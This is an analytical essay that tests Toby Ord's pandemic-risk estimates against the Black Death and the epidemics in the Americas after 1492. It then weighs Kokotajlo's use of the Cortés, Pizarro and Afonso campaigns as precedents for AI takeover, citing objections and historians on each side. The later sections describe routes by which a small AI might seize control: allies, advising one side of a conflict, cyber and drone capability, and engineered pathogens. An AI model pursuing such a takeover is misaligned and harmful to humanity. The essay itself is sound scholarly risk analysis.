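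Recent work on the Black Death also narrows the gap. Ord assumes it killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans. Our World in Data puts the toll at 50–60% of Europe, or about 50 million people, based on newer studies by the historians Ole Benedictow and John Aberth, who drew on many newly digitised parish, tax and court records. If the world then held 400 million people, Europe's dead alone were 12.5% of it. Ord's top figure for worldwide deaths would allow only 6 million more in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia, and nobody has a comprehensive count for those regions. The higher European toll isn't settled either, since other estimates are nearer 40%, but anyone who accepts it should probably rank the Black Death first.

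The two tolls are also not strictly comparable. A fall in population over six years is almost entirely due to deaths, but the American decline over a century could be larger or smaller than the number of people who died.

### The share of those affected, and the speed

The Americas rank first by a wide margin in the share of the affected population that died. The loss exceeds even Benedictow's 60% estimate for Europe if the contact population was above 15 million, and almost every modern estimate is well above that. With a contact population of 25 million, the loss is still 76%. This ranking hardly depends on the disputed size of the contact population, so it is a much safer claim than the one about world share.

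A share of "those affected" can mislead because it depends on where one draws the boundary. Any disaster looks total if the boundary is tight enough, such as one drawn around a single village where everyone died or left. Here, though, the Americas lost a far larger share of their people than Europe did, from a population of similar size. Koch and colleagues compare their estimate of 60.5 million people in the Americas with 70 to 88 million in Europe at the start of the sixteenth century.

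The order reverses when the episodes are ranked by speed. Ord's figures for the Black Death work out to 0.8–2.3% of the world's people a year, and those for the plague of Justinian to about 1%. The influenza killed 3–6% in roughly two years. The 11.8% loss in the Americas, spread over a century, averages about 0.1% a year.

The worst years were deadlier than the average, but they too fall short of the Black Death. Acuna-Soto and colleagues estimate that the smallpox of 1520 killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico. If the Inca territory held 20 million people and lost 30–50% of them later in the decade, another 6 to 10 million died there. Together, these estimates give 11 to 18 million deaths in about ten years, or 2.4–3.9% of a world population of 460 million. The worst decade we can reconstruct from the records was thus about as deadly for the world as the plague of Justinian or a low estimate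 of the 1918 influenza. It killed between a fifth and a third of the population of the Americas.

The difference matters when forecasters set a threshold for catastrophe. In its tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In 1520 that would have meant about 46 million deaths in five years. The American epidemics probably killed more people than that in total, but nowhere near that many in any five-year period. The Black Death meets the threshold only if its toll was near the top of Ord's range. If its deaths fell evenly over six years, it would have had to kill about 12% of the world's population to qualify.

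The slow pace also explains why the disaster barely shows in world population totals. McEvedy and Jones's atlas shows the world's population growing from 425 million in 1500 to 545 million in 1600, and it still grows if their American decline is replaced with the much steeper one that Koch and colleagues estimate. Between 1300 and 1400, by contrast, the same atlas shows a slight fall in world population.

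The epidemics were "the worst catastrophe in proportion to population" for the population that suffered them. For the world as a whole, that claim is about as likely to be true as false, and for any short period it is false.

### What Ord infers about survival

Ord starts his argument about how much loss civilisation can absorb with the great bubonic plagues. These plagues killed 25–50% of people in the affected regions but did not bring down a whole continent, and civilisation in those regions faltered and then recovered. Ord concludes that civilisation would probably survive similar death rates in future, "even if they were global in scale". The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the argument at length in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023).

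The weak point in the argument is the step from one region to the whole world. A region that loses a third of its people can still buy grain, hire craftsmen and copy books from places that escaped. Fourteenth-century Europe had less of this help because the plague also struck its nearest trading partners, the Middle East and North Africa. Europe's experience of the plague is therefore a fairly good model for a worldwide disaster.

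Ord draws no comparable inference from the Americas. A 90% loss is far outside the 25–50% range in his claim, so it cannot refute that claim, but the dates make the case more awkward for him. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, a year after smallpox had killed 30–50% of the people of Mexico. The Spaniards seized the Inca ruler in 1532, a few years after epidemics had killed a similar share of his subjects. Most of the 90% loss came later, so both empires fell after losses of the size that Europe survived.

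Disease was only one cause of the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires, and how much it contributed is a question for the history of the conquest. Their situation differed from that of fourteenth-century Europe, which nobody invaded from a continent that the plague had spared. Europeans fought wars during the Black Death, but their enemies were dying too. In Mexico and Peru, the invaders were much less vulnerable to the diseases than the defenders, and their own countries were sending reinforcements. Ord's inference holds for a disease that strikes everyone alike, but it is much less secure where an unharmed rival is ready to take advantage.

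The later history gives him more support. According to figures from the Royal Society of Canada, Guatemala's Indigenous population fell by 93.4% between contact and its low point in the 1620s. It recovered intermittently and regained its contact level only around 1925. Today Guatemala has a higher share of Indigenous citizens than any other Latin American country except Bolivia. In Mexico, about 15% of 129 million people count as Indigenous, or some 19 million, which is close to the usual estimate of the total population there in 1519.

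Some peoples came much closer to disappearing. Koch and colleagues cite the Xinguano of the upper Xingu river in Brazil, who once occupied thousands of towns but numbered around 500 when researchers first surveyed them fully in the 1950s. Farming also contracted unevenly. At seven of fourteen sites in Central and South America with suitable pollen records, researchers link changes in vegetation to depopulation after Europeans arrived. At four others, people used the land more intensively after contact, and at the remaining three, they had left before 1492.

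Whether these societies survived depends on what counts as survival. States and ruling institutions mostly did not last, while languages, farming and the peoples themselves often did. The episode was not an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, because humanity as a whole kept its potential. But it is poor evidence that a society can rebuild unaided after losing nine-tenths of its members, because the survivors recovered under foreign rule and in contact with continents that had never collapsed. After a worldwide loss of 90%, there would be no such continents and no outside conqueror, so the American case could make a global disaster look either more survivable or more hopeless than it would be.

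### From past pandemics to present risk

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. The death tolls are only background to the first estimate, which he bases mainly on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. At a risk of 1% per century, this chance is about 2 in a billion, so natural risk can't have been anywhere near that high. The chance is 14% at a risk of 1 in 1,000, 37% at 1 in 2,000, and 82% at 1 in 10,000.

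Humanity's own survival therefore rules out a risk of 1% but not one of 0.1%. Ord calls anything above 0.1% incompatible with the evidence, but he bases that partly on how long similar species have lasted. He grants that crowding, travel and medicine have since changed the risk, and that "we were previously sitting on a powerful argument that the risk was tiny". But he thinks it unlikely that the risk has reached 1% per century, which would be at least twenty times the 1 in 2,000 he takes as the historical limit. He expects most of the remaining danger to come from a collapse of civilisation that nobody manages to reverse.

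Thorstad objects that none of this supports 1 in 10,000. The history suggests resilience, and the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. Both are evidence that the risk is low, but they don't indicate how low, and Thorstad notes that such probabilities can be 1 in 10 billion or smaller. He is right. Ord has shown that the risk is small, but the number itself is a judgement. If the true risk were 1 in 10 billion per century, humanity's survival so far would have been almost certain, compared with 82% likely at Ord's figure. Survival is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure, which makes it very weak evidence for choosing between the two.

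Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would include even one existential catastrophe. As a reader replied beneath the post, the relevant sample is 10,000 natural pandemics of every kind, some far deadlier than Covid-19. The American epidemics belong in that sample, and they are the closest recorded case to the route Ord considers most likely, in which a society collapses without its people dying out. Civilisations are too recent for the fossil record to bear on that route, so it is odd that Ord makes so little use of the American epidemics, the one case that does.

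In *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk* (2018), David Manheim argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analysts thought. They had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because history contains almost none. Manheim argues that historical data suffer from selection bias and that the causes of the risk change over time. Peoples who died out left few records, and nobody would survive to record a pandemic that killed everyone.

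The Americas illustrate the problem of changing causes. Their peoples had lived apart from Eurasia and Africa for about 13,000 years. Someone in Mexico in 1491 who knew that history and reasoned from survival as Ord does would have put the risk of a continental collapse at no more than about 2% per century. Smallpox arrived within thirty years. The danger had grown by far more than a factor of twenty, with no sign of it in the earlier record. The same thing can't happen to all of humanity today, because there is no larger, separate population carrying unfamiliar human diseases. But the example shows that a long record of safety is weak evidence once conditions change.

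Other researchers have put natural risk higher than Ord does. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 5% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and a 0.05% chance that one would cause human extinction, implying that about one such disaster in a hundred would end in extinction. A billion deaths would be about an eighth of humanity now, close to the share of the world's population that died in the Americas according to the median estimate. The same participants put the risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic at 2%, slightly below Ord's 1 in 30, which also includes existential catastrophes other than extinction.

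That second estimate is more than 300 times Ord's figure for natural pandemics, and he bases almost none of it on the epidemics after 1492. He gives the higher estimate because people may design a weapon to kill, whereas natural germs evolve to spread and kill their hosts only as far as that helps them spread. As the techniques get cheaper, more people can use them, and a few of those people may want to kill everyone. He said on the podcast that he expects more of the risk to come from such groups than from states.

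Thorstad finds this case thin as well. He points out that the Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons without producing one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. In a thousand-page report for the US government on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more infectious or deadly, the worst outcome modelled was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. He also denies that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that is Ord's example of the motive, wanted to destroy humanity. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could have destroyed humanity with a biological weapon by 2023. They are weaker reasons to doubt a forecast for a whole century, because the techniques will keep improving.

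In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had "moved that far" and that for pandemics the changes pointed in no clear direction. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, and governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Gain-of-function research had continued much as before, and language models were making dangerous knowledge easier to obtain. But several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, and there were promising new methods for detecting unknown germs and cleaning indoor air. All his evidence on pandemics came from the previous five years, and he did not return to the Americas or the Black Death.

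## The conquest of the Americas as a precedent for AI takeover

Writers on AI risk draw two lessons from this history. The first, which is not Ord's argument, is that a small force can overthrow much larger societies. That would make it easier to believe in an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of its people. The second is that a new pathogen can kill on an enormous scale.

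The best-known version of the argument about small forces is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century to a common view of AI takeover, which he described that June in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On this view, an AI would start out in a laboratory with almost no money or resources, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

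### Three campaigns

| Commander | European soldiers | Target | Dates | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final assault | Aztec empire | 1519–1521 | smallpox from 1520 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 at first | Inca empire | 1532–1572 | epidemic and civil war before he arrived |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 | ports around the Indian Ocean | 1506–1513 | no part in his success |

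Cortés landed in Mexico with 13 horses and a few cannons, against his superiors' orders. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the capital had begun to rebel, and in July 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés regrouped among the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and returned in May 1521 with a huge Indigenous army.

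Pizarro got close to the Inca ruler Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace. He then ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, governed for months through the captive ruler, murdered him, and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. Manco Inca, one of Pizarro's later puppet rulers, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city.

Afonso, a Portuguese commander, wanted to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean trade. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed this plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year.

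Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world even with a minuscule share of the world's resources, only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, very little knowledge of the place it is invading, and serious quarrels in its own ranks. Pizarro, for example, fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest.

Kokotajlo thinks that if the same holds for AI, better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and propaganda might be enough for a takeover, without swarms of self-replicating nanobots. An AI could also advise one side in a human conflict and end up as that side's real ruler. He concludes only that, in mildly favourable circumstances, a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think.

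Whether the Spanish advantage was moderate depends on the comparison. In his talk, Kokotajlo pointed out that the Spaniards' handguns took two minutes to reload, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour. But the peoples of Mexico and Peru had no horses, steel or ocean-going ships, so the gap was much wider than the one between European armies that fought each other.

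Kokotajlo also doubts that equipment fully explains the conquests. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his weapons and then left. He attributes the rest to experience, since the Spaniards had already conquered other peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. This part of the explanation applies less easily to AI, because no AI will have practised taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence could make up for the lack of practice.

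Three successes would prove little if many similar attempts had failed. Kokotajlo's idea predicted that there would be a third case, and he had not heard of Afonso until he went looking for one, which counts in his favour. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had explored the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. Most of these parties failed because they never found an empire to conquer, but anyone estimating a small force's chances at the outset would still have to count them.

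### Did disease do the work?

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that the Aztec and Inca empires fell mainly because of Old World diseases, and that Kokotajlo had barely mentioned these diseases. Many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas, Barnett argued, but Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to these diseases. But Europeans also died in large numbers from diseases they caught in Africa, and that alone could have kept them out. As Kokotajlo replied, Africa would then not be a case where superior weapons and cunning had failed.

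Kokotajlo's main reply was that even if the conquistadors defeated societies 10,000 times their size after disease had destroyed 90% of those societies' strength, they still defeated the equivalent of societies 1,000 times their size. Barnett answered that a society's strength can fall further than its population. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, and many of the survivors are sick, disabled or nursing others. If its strength fell by 99.9%, the ratio would be only 10 to 1, and a victory for men with horses and steel would be much less surprising.

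Kokotajlo and Barnett both assumed too high a death toll during the campaigns of Cortés and Pizarro. Kokotajlo later noticed that much of the 90% population loss came after those campaigns. This weakens Barnett's case, but the timing of the deaths matters more than their number.

The timing of the epidemic in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox struck the capital only after the Spaniards had fled, so it did not help Cortés win his first allies, enter the city or seize the emperor, Moctezuma. But by then Cortés had lost his hostage and much of his army, and had little left but his alliances. His victory in 1521 came after the epidemic, which had killed Moctezuma's successor. The campaign therefore shows that a small force could get inside an empire without help from disease, but not that it could have brought the empire down without that help.

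Kokotajlo also points out that smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. If it killed 40% of the Indigenous warriors on each side, the odds between the two armies would hardly have changed, but Spaniards would have made up a larger share of Cortés's army, because most of them were immune. A ratio of 100 allied warriors to each Spaniard would have fallen to 60, and later epidemics lowered it further. Disease may therefore better explain why the Spaniards, and not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico than why the Aztecs lost. Barnett made the related point that only the Spaniards prospered after the war.

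The timing in Peru supports Barnett. The epidemic that killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac also killed his chosen heir, and two of his surviving sons fought a civil war over the throne. Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that the worst of the epidemic was over by then, and that civil wars are common anyway. Both points are fair, but this civil war grew out of the epidemic and left Pizarro facing a divided empire.

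Afonso is the only commander who clearly had no help from plague or civil war, but he also did not bring down an empire, as the others did. Barnett described his conquests as mostly trading ports. Kokotajlo replied that one of them, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. Afonso's career is good evidence that a small, well-equipped force can beat larger ones and hold strategic points, but much weaker evidence that it can take control of a whole society, as a takeover would require.

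### The predictions and the withdrawn caveat

After these objections, Kokotajlo added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He then decided to read more history. To avoid fitting the facts to his existing view, he published predictions before he had read far into his first book, William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru.

Kokotajlo was 80% confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. He later put the chance at "definitely" above 10% and possibly above 50%. Cortés had in effect ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. The rebellion that drove him out might not have happened if his men had not massacred Aztec nobles at a festival while he was away.

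Some of Kokotajlo's other predictions were also right. Pizarro had learned from Cortés, and even interviewed him beforehand, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. But the Aztecs had gathered much better intelligence about the Spaniards than Kokotajlo expected, and he could not decide whether their diplomacy had been worse than the Spaniards'.

Kokotajlo published his predictions, which is a good safeguard, but they tested the disease question only weakly. They were loosely worded, and he judged them himself from one old narrative. For Peru, he predicted that Pizarro would have done as well if the population had simply been smaller and a civil war had happened anyway, but the epidemic set off that war. He also gave a 60% chance that he would find evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards keep control. He scored that prediction "probably not", but admitted he might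 have forgotten about it by the time he reached the relevant chapters.

A chance above 10% is also compatible with Barnett's objection. If Cortés had a 15% chance without smallpox and an 80% chance with it, most of his chance of success came from smallpox. A 15% chance would still alarm anyone facing a similar invader. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore supports his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, but it does not show that disease was a minor factor.

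After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct. He should have kept it, because both American cases happened in times of disruption. Pizarro benefited from a civil war, and Cortés won only after an epidemic. The caveat would have weakened his argument only slightly, since ordinary wars and rebellions also create openings for outsiders, as he had said himself.

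### Indigenous allies and slow control

Many historians reject the idea that a few hundred men conquered an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall disputes that small numbers of Spaniards brought down great empires "with stunning rapidity". According to Publishers Weekly's review, he argues that the Spaniards' Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered them and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between Indigenous peoples.

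The figures in Kokotajlo's essay for the final assault on Tenochtitlan support this. About 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 allies, so roughly 99% of the soldiers on Cortés's side were Indigenous. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The two armies may well have been similar in size, and the ratio of 10,000 to 1 does not match any battle in Mexico.

The Spaniards' technology also depended on local labour. Kokotajlo concluded from his reading that their small fleet on the lake around the city was extremely important and perhaps necessary for victory. A Spanish shipbuilder organised the work, but *Masters of the Land* (2023) describes how Native people built ships and canals during the war.

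Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential. In his talk, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a small force can start with weak opponents and work upwards. In Restall's account, Indigenous peoples were pursuing their own political aims, and the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards as much as the Spaniards used them. The two accounts are compatible, but Restall's makes the result depend more on quarrels that predated the invasion. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. An AI that followed Cortés's route would likewise need people, companies or governments that expected to gain from helping it.

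According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall also rejects the claim, made by Prescott among others, that the Spaniards had conquered all of Mexico by 1521. A letter from Cortés shows that a year later they were still strengthening their fortifications and relying on allies. This matters for Kokotajlo because Prescott was one of his main sources. In a discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader added that the Spaniards worked through local elites and existing tribute systems for years, and that the last Indigenous rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

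*Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education, complains that Restall sometimes attacks straw men, since few readers today believe the myths. This criticism is fair for the cruder myths, such as the idea that Indigenous people were inherently inferior, but less fair for the story of a tiny force toppling an empire, because that story is what attracted AI writers to the conquest.

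When a reader raised similar points and recommended Restall, Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when resistance becomes impossible. If nobody can expel the invaders after that date, they have already conquered the country, even if the worst harm takes another century. For AI, the equivalent is the time people have to react before unsafe systems hold too much political, social and military power to be removed.

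Kokotajlo's definition of conquest is sensible, but it is hard to date the conquest of Mexico or Peru by it. In Mexico in 1522, the allied peoples still greatly outnumbered the Spaniards and might have driven them out if they had acted together. In Peru, Manco Inca mounted a serious rebellion years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa. The chance to resist probably lasted well beyond the capture of either emperor. It shrank as more Spaniards arrived and further epidemics killed people who might have resisted, so disease matters even on this definition.

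### Recent uses of the analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the conquest as an analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would by default destroy humanity. Their chapter "We'd Lose" opens with an Aztec warrior watching Spanish boats approach. *Book review*, on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, explains that people today cannot picture the weapons of a superintelligence, just as the warrior would not understand a stick that kills whoever it points at. Quirk quotes their summary in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*: "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

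Kokotajlo cites the conquest to show that a moderate advantage can be enough to win, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use it to illustrate a gap so wide that the losers cannot foresee how they will lose. Guns are a poor example of such a gap. After reading about the conquest, Kokotajlo ranked guns below horses, steel armour and steel weapons, and he thought the Aztecs adapted to Spanish methods fairly quickly, though only after painful defeats.

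The book's argument does not depend on this example, however. Yudkowsky and Soares say a much weaker attack would suffice. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's fictional scenario, in which even an AI about as capable as a "moderately genius human" outcompetes humanity because it thinks faster, never rests and can copy itself. Cortés could not multiply his force this way and had to rely on recruits and allies.

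In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel considers conquest from the defenders' side. Even with centuries of hindsight, Zabel finds it unclear what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés might have delayed the conquest, but it might also have brought a worse reprisal, and vulnerability to disease made lasting independence unlikely. The Tlaxcalans did better by allying with the Spaniards, gaining exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms.

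Zabel also compares two British colonies. The Māori of New Zealand quickly acquired firearms, made war difficult for the British and obtained a treaty, while Aboriginal Australians received much less legal recognition. Zabel advises a weaker party to narrow the technological gap, coordinate, and learn as much as possible about the newcomers. Zabel based the essay on light reading, including a historical novel, so it is weak evidence about the conquest. But most of its advice would hold whether weapons, allies or smallpox decided the war in Mexico.

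### AI and new pathogens

Barnett thought the conquest pointed to a different danger, that an AI might engineer a pandemic to which it would be immune, as most of the Spaniards were to smallpox. The evidence on how much AI helps people with such work is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Much stronger models have since appeared. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher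 threshold, which covers novel weapons. The epidemics after 1492 are evidence of what a pathogen can do to people without immunity, but not of how hard it would be to make one.
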